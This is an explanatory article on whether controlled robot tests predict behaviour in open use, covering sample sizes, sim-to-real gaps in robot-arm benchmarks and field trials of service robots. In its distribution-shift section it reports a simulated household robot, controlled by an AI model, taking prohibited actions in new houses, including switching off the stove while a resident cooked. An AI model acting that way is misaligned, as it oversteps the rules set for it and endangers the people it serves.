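# Do controlled robot tests predict how robots behave in open society?

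## What a controlled test can say about open use

Robots now carry food along pavements, sweep station underpasses, recommend books to library visitors and operate as driverless taxis. Their makers usually put them through controlled tests first, which are trials in which the tester sets the place, the tasks, the people or the conditions. Open use is operation in ordinary public or private life, among people who never agreed to a test and whom nobody directs. Engineers, regulators and city councils use controlled tests to forecast how robots will behave in open use, because otherwise they could find out only by exposing the public to them.

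*Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) describes ten trials of a small wheeled robot that locates pedestrians with a laser scanner and a camera. A safety filter overrides the robot's planned motion when someone is on course to meet it. In each trial, one or two people deliberately walked across the robot's path, and it avoided a collision every time. For a shopping centre that wants to buy the robot, the trials show that it can avoid people who cross in front of it in the test location, when they cross as those people did. They do not yet give the shopping centre a collision rate, and the paper itself calls the exercise a demonstration.

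### From the simulator to the pavement

Simulation is the least realistic kind of test and the cheapest. A computer calculates the physics and generates the robot's camera images, and the robot's policy (the program, usually a trained neural network, that turns sensor data into actions) acts in that artificial world. Testers can run a simulation thousands of times without hurting anyone. But each result depends on the simulator's assumptions about friction, contact and light, and *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, lists wet and transparent surfaces among the things that simulators may get wrong. Engineers can also replay recordings from the field through the robot's software, a method that *Before Autonomy Takes Control* (2026) counts as a form of field testing. These recordings capture real conditions, but the people in them cannot react to the robot, as a pedestrian might by stepping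 aside.

A laboratory test adds real motors and friction, but the surroundings are still staged. In *Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments*, Memmesheimer, Overbeck and colleagues (2026) followed three service robots in Germany from staged settings to public ones between 2023 and 2025. Their litter-collecting robot first worked on 56 square metres of synthetic lawn laid on concrete, where testers had scattered a counted number of cigarette butts and bottle caps. It later did the same job on a public lawn in Munich. Laboratory tests can also use stand-ins for people. Some safety standards for laser scanners represent a human body with a cylinder wrapped in material about as dark as black corduroy trousers. Memmesheimer and colleagues point out that industrial standards mostly assume a healthy adult worker who knows the risks, an assumption that does not hold for a toddler in a park.

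Vehicles that are too fast or too heavy for a laboratory go to a test track, a closed road with real surfaces and weather but no real traffic. The next stage is a supervised pilot, in which the robot does its actual job in public while an authority limits where it may go and watches the results. Chicago is running one for delivery robots. According to CBS News' *Chicago Ald. Daniel La Spata seeks feedback about rolling delivery robots*, the city licensed Coco in November 2024, a second company, Serve, joined in September 2025, and the pilot ends in May 2027 unless the City Council acts. A pilot of this sort already partly resembles open use because the people on Chicago's sidewalks did not agree to take part.

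Testers lose some control with each step towards realism. In their public trials, Memmesheimer and colleagues could no longer set the weather, noise, network quality or number of visitors, and could only record them.

### Absolute and rank prediction

Absolute prediction means using a test to forecast the actual success or failure rate in use, such as one dropped parcel in fifty. Rank prediction means using a test only to forecast which of several systems will do better. A test can rank systems correctly even when the rates it predicts are badly wrong.

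In *YUBI-Real2Sim*, Nishizawa, Ohkawa and colleagues (2026) built simulated copies of three real robot workstations and set three tasks at each, such as putting a pen into a box. They compared two policies on each task, giving each policy 20 trials on the real robot and 80 in the simulator. In eight of the nine comparisons, the policy that did better in simulation also did better in reality. However, the simulated success rates differed from the real ones by an average of 31 percentage points.

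Both can be true because subtracting one success rate from another cancels any error they share. In this simulator, an object attaches itself to the gripper as soon as both fingers touch it, so the robot never loses an object to a weak grip. A simplification like that tends to raise every policy's success rate. If it added 30 points to each, the rates would be useless, but the gap between them would stay the same. In one clear example, *SO-101 Bench* (2026) reports that five policies ranked in the same order in simulation and on a real robot, although all five scored higher in simulation.

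Simulation can rank two policies in the wrong order when its error is much larger for one than for the other. In the comparison that came out backwards, one policy succeeded 40% of the time on the real robot and 37.5% in simulation, which is a close match. The other succeeded 35% of the time on the real robot and 73.75% in simulation. The real order is somewhat uncertain, because 40% against 35% over 20 trials is eight successes against seven. *Physical AI* estimates that telling a 60% policy from a 70% one takes about 356 trials of each. Still, the simulator gave a 36-point lead to a policy that had no visible lead on the real robot.

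A developer choosing between two policies may only need a test that predicts which will perform better. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) accordingly judges simulators mainly by whether they preserve rankings and patterns of failure. But a city council deciding whether to allow robots on its pavements needs to know how often they will hit someone, because even the best of five robots may hit people too often.

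### What a test without failures proves

So how much absolute prediction can a clean test support? Suppose that a robot fails each task with the same unknown probability *p*, and that the outcome of one trial has no bearing on the next. The chance that it completes *n* trials without a failure is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. Statisticians conventionally rule out any *p* so high that a clean run would have happened less than one time in twenty. The borderline value satisfies

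(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

This is the 95% upper limit on the failure rate. When *p* is small, the natural logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p*, and the logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so the limit is about 3/*n*. Medical researchers call this formula the "rule of three" and use it for side effects that never appeared in a drug trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* dates the rule's first discussion in the medical literature to 1975.

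| Clean trials | Upper limit on failure rate | 3/*n* | Failures still possible at 100 tasks a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% | about 26 a day |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% | 9 or 10 a day |
| 80 | 3.7% | 3.8% | about 4 a day |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% | 1 a day |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 1 every ten days |

Most research reports on robots rest on 20 to 40 trials, according to *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025). A robot that completes 30 trials without a failure may have a true failure rate of zero, but it could also fail nine or ten times a day when doing 100 tasks a day. A robot that unreliable would still pass all 30 trials about one time in twenty. Ruling out more than one failure a month by the same one-in-twenty standard would take about 9,000 trials without a failure, or three months of work at 100 tasks a day.

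For the robot that avoided pedestrians in all ten trials, the limit on the failure rate is 26%. The same limit applies to each test condition in *CeDR-Nav* (2026), which reports 80 navigation trials without a failure, ten in each of eight conditions. Pooling all 80 trials lowers the limit to 3.7%, but that figure doesn't apply to someone who plans to use the robot in only one of those conditions.

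All of this assumes that the robot faces the same situations in testing as in use. Under the formal condition given by Badithela and colleagues, the tester must pick test environments independently and at random from the same distribution of environments in which the robot will work. Thirty trials in one corridor on one afternoon do not meet this condition.

Suppose that one situation in ten in open use is of a kind that never came up in the test, while the other nine resemble it. The test gives no information about the new kind, so in the worst case the robot fails there every time. The upper limit on its failure rate after 30 clean trials then rises from 9.5% to 18.6%, and more trials of the old kind cannot bring it below 10%. *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts* (2023) offers formulas that correct such limits for a gap between simulation and reality,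 but they require a figure for that gap, which nobody has measured before release.

### Why a result may not carry over

**Distribution shift** is a difference between the situations in which engineers trained or tested a system and those in which people use it. *HomeLoop* (2026) shows that even a move from one simulated house to another can change a robot's behavior. It tested Gemma, an AI model, as the controller of a simulated household robot, first in one main test house and then in ten others. On matched tasks, the success rate fell from 60.3% to 42.0%. All the tasks were feasible, since a scripted program had completed them. In 15 of the runs in the new houses, the robot did something the rules prohibited, which it had never done in the main run. It switched off the stove while a resident was cooking in seven of the eight houses where the situation came up.

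The usual defence is to fix an operating domain, meaning the places, speeds, weather and other conditions for which a maker or regulator approves a robot. A delivery robot restricted to walking pace in a few named districts will meet fewer surprises. The defence works if the definition of the domain covers the differences that matter. "Family homes" would be a natural operating domain for a household robot, but it would not have ruled out the stove problem.

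Tests of an affordable size usually miss **rare events**. In 2026 a Serve robot drove through the glass wall of a Chicago bus shelter. Serve told CBS News that its robots had completed hundreds of thousands of deliveries since 2025 without a serious incident (*Delivery robot goes viral after crashing into West Town bus shelter*). Within a week a Coco robot had shattered another shelter, which Coco called the first such collision in more than a million miles (The Spokesman-Review, *Food delivery robots shatter 2 Chicago bus shelters*). If the true rate is roughly one per million miles, a 1,000-mile trial would have about a one-in-a-thousand chance of including such a crash. The worst accidents involving driverless cars are rarer still, so the mileage needed to prove safety is itself a problem.

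Both figures come from the companies, and a count of zero is reliable only if the search was thorough. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, advises checking how thoroughly a trial looked for harm before accepting a finding of no harm. The organiser of a Chicago petition against the robots says he has gathered hundreds of incident reports. He and Serve presumably count different things.

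**Changes after the test** mean that the robot in public use may differ from the one that passed. Memmesheimer and colleagues worked with commercial machines that their developers kept improving throughout the three years, and they acknowledge keeping no systematic record of the software versions. Even a small change can matter a great deal. *Physical AI* cites a simulated benchmark in which a shift in camera viewpoint cut one policy's success from 95.3% to 16.8%, and it warns that even a new control rate (how often per second the policy issues commands) changes the system being evaluated. Strictly speaking, an update resets the *n* in 3/*n* to zero unless the engineers can show that it leaves the tested behaviour unchanged.

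People react to robots, and the people in a test are rarely typical. *Stability and Comfort in Mobile Robot-Pedestrian Interactions* (2026) used 32 volunteers, 20 of whom already knew mobile robots, and reported an expected bias in the robots' favour. In *Exposing real-world challenges using HRI in the wild* (HRI is human-robot interaction), Cass, Striegnitz and colleagues describe testing a robot on a less friendly sample, the people passing through a busy campus hallway at Union College in New York State. A hidden operator made the robot ask passers-by to press a number on a keypad. Of the 1,658 people who walked past, 714 engaged with the robot, counting those who only looked, and 108 did what it asked.

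When the robot turned to follow people, the number who engaged rose from 313 to 401, but the number who completed the task rose only from 51 to 57, a difference that could be due to chance. The team had assumed that attention would lead to help, and they would have concluded from a laboratory test of attention that the turning worked.

People's reactions can also make a robot look better than it is. The Chicago petitioner told CBS News that when a delivery robot came towards him, "we instinctively got out of its way". If a robot has no recorded collisions, that may be partly because pedestrians avoided it.

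### Robots that direct or judge people

Passers-by complicate a sweeping robot's work, but someone can still check whether the floor is clean. A robot is harder to test in a role of authority, a position whose holder may direct, judge or sanction other people. Suppose a robot traffic officer gives the correct signal in 30 trials out of 30. The 9.5% limit then applies only to whether the signal is correct. The signal is meant to stop cars, and whether they stop is up to the drivers.

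Testing whether people comply with a robot's request requires people who are free to ignore it, and they are hard to find in a laboratory. Cass and colleagues expect that laboratory subjects would do whatever task the experimenters specified. In their hallway test, where passers-by had no obligation to respond, about one in fifteen complied. This figure does not predict obedience to a robot officer, because the robot politely asked people to press a key rather than ordering them to, and its voice was no louder than the surrounding noise. It does show that a robot can deliver a request correctly and most people may still not comply.

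People's responses will also change over time. Drivers who discover that nothing happens when they ignore the robot may ignore it more often, while drivers who are fined may ignore it less. 3/*n* was derived on the assumption that *p* is a fixed property of the machine, but here *p* depends on what people have learned about the machine so far. Compliance is a misleading measure of success, because people may obey a wrong signal as readily as a right one. A test of a robot in such a role therefore has to count correct decisions and people's responses separately.

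## Robot arms: simulated scores against real ones

A robot arm that moves objects around a table doesn't give people orders or encounter passers-by, so it is easier to test than a delivery robot or a robot traffic officer. Engineers can run the same manipulation policy, which controls how the arm grasps and moves things, in a simulator and on a real arm, then compare the success rates. Several research teams published such comparisons in 2026. Their simulators usually ranked policies in roughly the right order, but the simulated success rates were often wrong by 20 percentage points or more, sometimes too high and sometimes too low.

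### How an arm gets its score

The SO-101 is a 3D-printed arm whose parts cost about $120 to $150. *SO-101 Bench* tests policies for it in a digital twin, a simulated copy of one particular arm, room and set of objects. The simulator calculates the physics 240 times a second. The policy receives images from two cameras and the positions of the arm's joints 30 times a second, and outputs a movement each time.

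The simulator tracks every object's position, so it can score each run automatically. If the instruction is to put an object in a bin, the run succeeds once the object's centre has stayed inside the bin's outline for five seconds without the arm touching it. The run fails if the arm pushes the bin more than half an inch or if 30 seconds run out.

On the real arm, an operator does this work. The operator overlays the outlines of the simulated objects on the overhead camera image, moves the real objects until they match the outlines, starts the policy and applies the same rules by eye. Each layout therefore produces one simulated result and one real result.

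Some teams also give partial credit. In *RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), three evaluators independently scored each real trial and gave points for completing some of the steps. The best policy in the real trials earned 22.9 points out of 100 but finished 12.8% of its tasks, so a score can be well above a success rate.

### Three measures of agreement

In *SimFoundry*, Ranawaka, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested five policies on a fruit-serving task. All five turn camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. The robotics company Physical Intelligence makes the two π models, and NVIDIA makes the GR00T models.

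| Policy | Real success | Simulated success |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 72% | 80% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 40% | 32% |
| DreamZero | 8% | 12% |
| GR00T N1.6 | 4% | 20% |
| π0 | 0% | 4% |

The Pearson correlation, *r*, measures how close such pairs come to lying on a straight line. If *x* is a policy's real rate, *y* its simulated rate, and x̄ and ȳ are the averages, then

*r* = Σ(*x* − x̄)(*y* − ȳ) / √(Σ(*x* − x̄)² × Σ(*y* − ȳ)²).

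The Pearson correlation between simulated and real success rates is 0.96, on a scale from −1 to 1. The correlation is 1 whenever the points fall on a rising straight line, so a simulator that halved every success rate would still score 1.

The Spearman rank correlation, ρ, depends only on the order of the policies. When there are no ties, ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)), where *n* is the number of policies and *d* is the difference between a policy's real rank and its simulated rank. The simulator swapped DreamZero and GR00T N1.6, so each has a *d* of 1, and ρ is 1 − 12/120, or 0.90.

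The third measure, the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV), reflects how serious the simulator's ranking errors are. For each policy, it takes the largest gap in real scores between that policy and any other that the simulator ranked wrongly against it. The MMRV is the average of these gaps over all the policies. A policy with no violation counts as zero, so a perfect ranking scores zero. The simulator swapped DreamZero and GR00T N1.6, which are four points apart on the real arm, so the MMRV is (0.04 + 0.04)/5, or 0.016. If it had swapped π0.5 and π0 instead, the MMRV would have been far higher.

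All three measures test how well the simulator predicts rankings, or something close to that, so adding 20 points to every simulated rate would not change them.

### Rates that miss in both directions

*SO-101 Bench* ran five policies on the same 45 layouts, once in simulation and once on the real arm. None of the policies had trained on data from the real setup. The strongest was an AI agent in which a language model, GPT-6.1 Sol, writes code to move the arm and uses Galaxea 0.5, another of the five policies, for grasping.

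| Policy | Simulated | Real | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol with Galaxea 0.5 | 84% | 64% | 20 |
| Galaxea 0.5 | 67% | 53% | 13 |
| GR00T N1.7 | 56% | 24% | 31 |
| π0.5 | 49% | 18% | 31 |
| MolmoAct2 | 24% | 16% | 9 |

The order is the same in both columns, so the Spearman correlation is 1.00 and the MMRV is zero. However, every simulated rate is too high. The simulated and real results differed in 67 of the 225 pairs. In 57 of those, the policy succeeded in simulation and failed on the real arm, and the reverse happened in the other 10. Random variation would have split them about evenly, so bad luck on the real arm cannot explain the high simulated rates.

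One cause of the gap between simulated and real scores was that the real bin weighed far less than the simulated one, so the arm shifted it more easily. GR00T N1.7 put a single object in the bin in nine out of nine simulated runs but in only three out of nine real ones. Many of the larger objects were also simulated at 0.7 to 0.9 times their real size.

The simulator was better at showing where policies fail. In a separate experiment, *SO-101 Bench* compared one policy trained and tested on the real arm with another trained and tested in simulation, across 15 combinations of task and object type. Much the same combinations were difficult for both (*r* = 0.86). Both failed with familiar objects mostly by putting the right object in the wrong place, and with unfamiliar kinds of object mostly by choosing the wrong one or failing to grasp it. A developer could use this to decide what to work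 on next, even without trusting the simulated percentages.

SimFoundry's simulated success rates can fall far below the real ones, so its users could discard working policies if they followed *SO-101 Bench*'s recommendation to treat a simulated rate as an upper bound on the real one. SimFoundry builds its simulated scenes automatically from a video. It estimates depth, isolates each object, generates a 3D shape for it and uses an AI model to assign its mass and friction. Over seven tasks, its results had an average Pearson correlation of 0.911 with real results and an average mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) of 0.018. Yet on a dish-stacking task, the policy π0 succeeded in every real trial and in 34% of simulated ones. On a trash-disposal task, π0.5 succeeded 48% of the time in reality and 4% in simulation.

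The simulated and real rates differed by an average of 9 points on the four easier tasks and 36 points on the three harder ones, for which the team had given the policies extra training on real demonstrations. The simulated rate was sometimes too high rather than too low, as when GR00T N1.7 cleared a table in 28% of simulated trials but 8% of real ones.

The correlations for the three harder tasks are also weaker evidence than they look, because each was calculated from only three policies. On dish stacking *r* was 0.88, but three pairs of unrelated, normally distributed numbers would produce a correlation at least that high about one time in six.

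When a policy fails at the first step of a long task, the result doesn't show how well it would have handled the rest. Ranawaka and colleagues therefore started some simulated runs partway through the task. On a task that involves putting a marker in a drawer, π0 succeeded in 48% of real trials but only 4% of simulated ones. When the simulation began with the drawer already open, its success rate rose to 52%. This suggests that the simulator is inaccurate mainly when the arm opens the drawer, which is useful for diagnosis. But 52% is not a good prediction of the real 48%, because only the real arm had to open the drawer.

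The same team ran its policies through PolaRiS, another simulator built from scans of real scenes, and the average correlation with real scores was more than 0.59 lower. When the task was to put a cup in a bowl, GR00T N1.6 had the lowest real success rate of the five policies, at 68%, but the highest in PolaRiS, at 76%. PolaRiS predicts real results better when policies first get brief training on its simulated images, a step the team skipped for both simulators. Even so, a good correlation in one simulator doesn't show that another is reliable.

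### How much a matching order proves

*RoboLab* (Yang, Dagli and colleagues, 2026) ran each policy ten times on each of 120 simulated tabletop tasks. Four of the policies also had ratings from RoboArena, where evaluators at different sites compare pairs of policies on real arms. RoboArena converts the results into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. The four policies ranked in the same order in simulation as on real arms: π0.5, π0-FAST, π0 and PaliGemma.

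Four policies can be ranked in 24 ways, so a random ranking would match about 4% of the time. The perfect match is therefore some evidence that the simulator works. But the papers describing the four policies appeared in April 2025, January 2025, October 2024 and July 2024 respectively, so ranking the policies from newest to oldest gives the same perfect match without any simulation. A harder test would include an older policy that beats a newer one.

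RoboLab's match also doesn't predict how well a policy will perform in absolute terms. Elo ratings describe which policy tends to win a comparison, and two policies that both drop most objects can still have very different ratings. Yang and colleagues therefore rely on the rank correlation, and the Pearson correlation was only 0.68.

Five policies have 120 possible orders, so the perfect match in *SO-101 Bench* is less likely to be luck. But the real order is uncertain. On the real arm, π0.5 succeeded eight times and MolmoAct2 seven, so one more failure by π0.5 would have tied them. The agent's lead over Galaxea 0.5, 29 successes to 24, could also be due to chance. The 95% interval for the MMRV runs from zero to 0.169, so quite serious ranking errors are still possible.

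RoboDojo tested more policies and found less agreement between simulated and real scores. Chen and colleagues tested 30 policies on 42 simulated tasks and ten of them on 18 real tasks, with 180 real trials per policy. They describe the two rankings as only partially aligned. For the ten policies tested in both settings, the Spearman correlation between average scores is 0.58. π0.5 came first in both rankings, but InternVLA-A1 rose from eighth in simulation to second on the real arms. Excluding InternVLA-A1 raises the correlation to 0.77.

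InternVLA-A1 scored zero on ten of the 18 real tasks. Three tasks (stacking bowls, standing bottles upright and storing something in a safe) accounted for more than four fifths of its total score. With different tasks, it might have ranked near the bottom. Chen and colleagues also did not design the real tasks as copies of the simulated ones, so the two rankings could disagree because of the simulator or because the tasks changed.

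A correlation of 0.58 is about as strong as RoboLab's 1.00 as evidence against pure chance. With ten policies, between 4% and 5% of random orders would reach at least 0.58, which is almost the same as the one in 24 chance of RoboLab's perfect match.

Rankings can also leave out behaviour that matters on a real machine. One of the RoboDojo policies, DM0, often sent unstable commands that made the real arms move erratically, and the testers had to watch it closely or intervene. Such movement can break equipment or hit someone, whereas in a simulator it can only lower the policy's score.

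### Correcting simulated trials with a few real ones

A simulator with the wrong success rates can still help to estimate the right one if engineers measure its error. Badithela and colleagues do this with a method called SureSim, which adapts a statistical technique known as prediction-powered inference. In its simplest form it works like this:

1. Draw a large number of situations at random from those in which the arm is to work, and recreate each one in the simulator.
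2. Run the policy in all of these simulations and take the average success rate.
3. Draw a smaller number of situations in the same way, and run the policy in each of them both in simulation and on the real arm.
4. For each of these pairs, subtract the simulated result from the real one, counting a success as 1 and a failure as 0.
5. Add the average difference to the simulated success rate from step 2.

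In symbols, with *N* simulations and *n* pairs,

estimate = (sum of simulated results)/*N* + (sum of real − simulated differences)/*n*.

In an invented example, a policy succeeds in 700 of 1,000 simulated trials, or 70%. Engineers then test it on another 50 layouts, both in simulation and on the real arm. It succeeds on 35 in simulation and 25 on the real arm. The average difference is (25 − 35)/50, or −20 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 70 − 20 = 50%.

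The 50 real trials alone would also have given 50%, so the simulations are worthwhile only if they reduce the uncertainty. That depends on how often the simulated and real results agree for the same layout. Suppose that ten layouts succeeded in simulation and failed on the real arm, and none did the reverse. The variance of the differences is then 10/50 − 0.2² = 0.16. The variance of the estimate is 0.16/50 + 0.21/1,000, or about 0.0034, where 0.21 is the variance of the simulated results (0.7 × 0.3). The standard error is the square root of this, 5.8 points, so the usual 95% interval runs from 39% to 61%. The 50 real trials alone give 36% to 64%, and engineers would need about 73 real trials to match the narrower interval without simulation.

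Suppose instead that 13 layouts succeeded only in simulation and three succeeded only on the real arm. The average difference is still −20 points and the estimate is still 50%. But the variance of the differences rises to 16/50 − 0.2² = 0.28, and the interval widens to 35–65%, which is slightly worse than ignoring the simulator.

In this example, the simple correction stops narrowing the estimate of a policy's success rate once simulated and real results disagree in about 14 of the 50 pairs, or 28%. The SO-101 simulator disagreed with the real arm in 30% of pairs, so on average the correction would not have narrowed the estimates for the five policies, even though the simulator ranked them correctly.

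Badithela and colleagues report needing 20 to 25% fewer real trials, both with a policy trained for one task and with a version of π0 trained for several. They also give an example in which the simulator was too inaccurate to reduce the number of real trials. Their intervals hold for any number of trials, as long as every result lies between 0 and 1, and are more cautious than the ones calculated above, which rely on a large-sample approximation.

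If the engineers pick real layouts that look easy to set up instead of drawing them at random, they may miss the cases where the simulator is most wrong and make the correction too small. They also have to measure the correction separately for each policy. The gap between simulated and real scores in *SO-101 Bench* ranged from 9 to 31 points, so applying MolmoAct2's correction to π0.5 would have left its estimate 22 points too high.

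### Drift within one laboratory

SureSim treats the results of real trials as the truth, but those results can change even when the policy does not. *SO-101 Bench* cites a laboratory with many robot arms where a camera went out of alignment and objects wore down during testing. RoboLab's simulations suggest that moving a camera can greatly affect results. On two simple tasks, π0.5 succeeded at least 90% of the time under every lighting change that Yang and colleagues tried, but only 60% of the time when they shifted the camera on the arm's wrist.

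The operator of the SO-101 compared the overhead camera's view with a reference picture before every real trial to catch such changes. Over all 225 trials, the camera moved by at most 2.6 pixels and the brightness changed by at most 7%. Galaxea 0.5, GR00T N1.7, π0.5 and MolmoAct2 also ran in alternating blocks, so that any slow change would affect them all. The GPT-6.1 Sol agent ran in a later session, so a slow change could have affected its narrow lead over Galaxea 0.5.

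RoboDojo fixes its arms, cameras and lights in standard positions. To see whether the results would hold, Chen and colleagues repeated the full set of 18 real tasks three times with each of three policies. The standard deviation of the overall success rate was at most 1.3 points. Individual tasks varied more, as expected with ten trials each. If a policy's true success rate on a task is 50%, chance alone gives a standard deviation of about 16 points between sets of ten trials. A laboratory that sees a task's success rate fall from 60% to 40% therefore cannot tell from ten trials whether anything has changed.

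### From the laboratory arm to a home or workplace

The "real" score in all these comparisons comes from another controlled test, in which an operator arranges the objects, the lighting stays much the same, and nobody else needs the table. *SO-101 Bench* also did not count the time the language model spent computing while the arm stood still, though that delay would matter to someone waiting for the arm at work. The agent's trials took a median of 197 seconds from start to finish, against 38 for Galaxea 0.5, and one of the agent's successful trials took 9.2 minutes.

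In *Contact-Anchored Policies*, Cui, Rayyan and colleagues (2026) tested a robot policy in more varied settings than a laboratory table. The policy receives a contact point, where the gripper should touch the object, rather than a written instruction. They ran it on Stretch, a mobile robot with one arm, in five settings absent from its training data: a kitchen, a couch, a meeting room, a storage cabinet and a work area. In each setting, the robot tried to pick up five unfamiliar objects ten times each, and it succeeded in 83% of the 250 attempts.

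The policy had succeeded 80% of the time in the team's simulator, EgoGym, which was designed for variety rather than realistic images and has 915 objects in randomly generated scenes. Another policy, π0.5, succeeded in 25% of trials on a fixed arm and 21% in simulation. For both policies, the real and simulated scores differ by less than five points, much less than most of those in *SO-101 Bench*. But the team had used EgoGym throughout development to find failures and adjust the first policy's grasping, and two policies are too few to show that a third policy's scores would match as closely.

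Cui and colleagues also sent the policy to Hello Robot, which makes Stretch, and to two research institutions for what they call independent evaluation. All three have co-authors on the paper, so the evaluations were only partly independent.

In the trials with an 83% success rate, a person had marked the contact point on each object. The rate was only slightly lower, at 81%, when an AI model chose the point instead. The team then had another AI model check each attempt and trigger up to ten retries, which raised the rate to 90%. In most of the remaining failures, the checking model had classified a failed attempt as a success. The researchers could see and record these mistakes, but a robot working alone in a kitchen would have stopped and logged the job as done.

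The researchers also chose the objects and set up each attempt. In a household, a cup the robot knocked over would still be lying there when it tried again, and someone might have moved a chair. Measuring the effect of such changes would mean leaving the robot in a kitchen that people use every day and counting its failures over weeks.

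## Service robots: from the laboratory to corridors, care homes and shops

Service robots greet, guide and serve people, so unlike a robot arm at a laboratory table, they can do their jobs only if people notice them, understand them and cooperate. Researchers often study these encounters in a laboratory, with volunteers who have come to meet a robot. Strangers in a corridor or residents of a care home may respond quite differently.

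### A robot that asks strangers for help

In the Union College hallway, only 6.5% of passers-by pressed the number that the robot asked for. Most (57%) never engaged with the robot, and 85% of those who did engage did not press the number.

Among the people who engaged, a slightly smaller share pressed the key when the robot turned to follow them (14%) than when it stood still (16%). The experiment was too small to show whether the extra attention the robot drew by turning led to more completed tasks. If the additional people had helped as often as the others, the number of completed tasks would have risen from 51 to about 65, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in five. Cass and colleagues also do not report how many people passed the robot in each condition, so the turning robot may have drawn more attention simply because more people passed it.

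Better evidence comes from the 606 people who engaged with the robot but did not help it. Cass and colleagues suggest several reasons. The hidden operator had a single camera with a narrow view and a lagging connection, so the robot often greeted people after they had walked past. Others could not hear it over the noise. Some seemed afraid, annoyed or reluctant to draw attention to themselves, although groups approached more readily. Some apparently realised that pressing the key helped no one, so the team proposed that in future the robot ask people to call the lift for it.

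Cass and colleagues plausibly expect that most of these obstacles would disappear in a laboratory, where the room is quiet, the volunteer expects to talk to a robot and an experimenter can explain why the task matters. However, they did not run the same robot in a laboratory to check.

### Drinks in care homes and a concert hall

In *Studying Drink-Serving Service Robots in the Real World*, Langedijk, Odabasi and colleagues describe similar surprises in care homes and public venues. They first observed the daily routine in a Danish care home, where residents live in units of five or six and often have dementia. There they also tested parts of SMOOTH, a large robot designed to carry laundry, guide residents and serve water. They then used SMOOTH to offer water in a university canteen and a concert hall lobby, and recorded about 200 interactions over three lunches and four afternoon or evening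 events. They also spent a week in a German care home with another robot, the Robotic Service Assistant, which served water and juice in a common room.

The robots' voices caused unexpected problems. While preparing the trials, the team had chosen synthetic speech that sounded very natural to them, but many older residents could not understand it, probably because of hearing loss. Researchers often had to repeat every sentence. In the concert hall, the voice was loud enough until a crowd gathered. When SMOOTH guided a resident through the Danish care home, its loudspeakers faced forwards, away from the resident walking behind it.

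Serving the drinks was also difficult. People put empty glasses back on SMOOTH's tray, where it was sometimes impossible to tell them from clean ones. When the drinks ran out in front of a group, some people went without, and several tried to tell the robot that its tray was empty. Almost every resident of the Danish home had a special drink in a special container. In Germany, someone had to make sure a resident with diabetes did not get the sugary juice. A robot could hand over the right cup in every laboratory trial and still give that resident the juice.

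The team could not fully control who took part, either. In Germany they had collected consent from residents and staff on the floors they were using, but relatives and residents from other floors came to visit. A care home is where the residents live, so researchers cannot close off a room to everyone who has not signed a consent form.

Langedijk and colleagues conclude that laboratory studies do not prepare researchers well enough for this work. Some problems are practical, such as a poor network connection or a late refill. But they also think that current models of human-robot interaction do not account well for groups or for people who turn up unexpectedly. They cite Jung and Hinds, who argue that studying one person at a time in a controlled setting gives an oversimplified picture.

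The team's evidence comes from observations and interviews. It shows that these problems occur, but not how often, and there was no matching laboratory trial. The team still recommends that developers build a realistic copy of the site in the laboratory and get the robot working there without any problem before they visit the real one. The team could have found a few of the failures without going to a care home. For example, they would probably have discovered that the synthetic voice was hard to understand if they had played it to a dozen older volunteers in a quiet room.

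### People who get in the way

Safety standards require robots like SMOOTH to carry red emergency stop buttons, and SMOOTH has one on each side. In the public trial, a researcher had to step in to keep a group of children from pressing one. Without supervision, the robot would have stopped in the middle of the room. The designers cannot hide the buttons, because a person in danger needs to reach them.

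According to Langedijk and colleagues' summary, *Why do children abuse robots?* (Nomura, Kanda and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot in a shopping mall that had particular difficulty with groups of children. Researchers can test in a laboratory whether a robot finds a way round someone who blocks it. But a volunteer who blocks a robot on request will also stop on request, and usually has no friends watching, so the test gives little indication of how often children will surround the robot in a mall or how long they will keep it up.

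Langedijk and colleagues cite work by Mutlu and Forlizzi, which found that even within one hospital, staff received a robot differently depending on how stressful their ward was. A field trial on a calm ward might therefore not predict how staff on a stressful ward would respond.

### What laboratories can show that hallways cannot

A laboratory researcher could reply that the hallway trial did not explain the low rate of help it found. The voice was too quiet, the greeting came late, the task was pointless and people were in a hurry, all at once. In a laboratory, an experimenter can change only the volume and attribute any difference to it.

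Laboratories can also detect effects with far fewer people. Suppose that a louder voice would raise the share of passers-by who help from 6.5% to 8.5%. The number of people needed for each version of the voice is roughly

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²,

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two rates. The constant 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at one in twenty, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. The answer is about 2,700 people per version, or 46 hours in a hallway as busy as the one at Union College, where the team recorded about 14 hours. Now suppose that the louder voice also raises the share of listeners who can repeat the request correctly from 50% to 80%. A laboratory could detect that with about 36 volunteers per version.

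The laboratory result would support the causal claim that, at this level of noise, a louder voice makes the request easier to understand. It would not show that people who understand the request will stop and help. To test that, researchers need people who are on their way somewhere else. A field study can also reveal problems that nobody thought to include in an experiment, such as the empty glasses on the tray.

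Researchers can run controlled comparisons in public places, as Cass and colleagues did when they compared a turning robot with a still one in the same hallway. Such a comparison can show what causes a change in behaviour in that place, if the experimenters assign the conditions fairly and collect enough data, but the result may not hold elsewhere. The team planned further studies in grocery stores and malls because they expected a different audience there.

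Field studies also have selection problems. In the canteen and concert hall, some people answered "no" to every question on the consent form, including whether they understood that taking part was voluntary. If one member of a group refuses consent, researchers may struggle to use the recording of the others. The people left in the data may therefore be more cooperative than the whole crowd.

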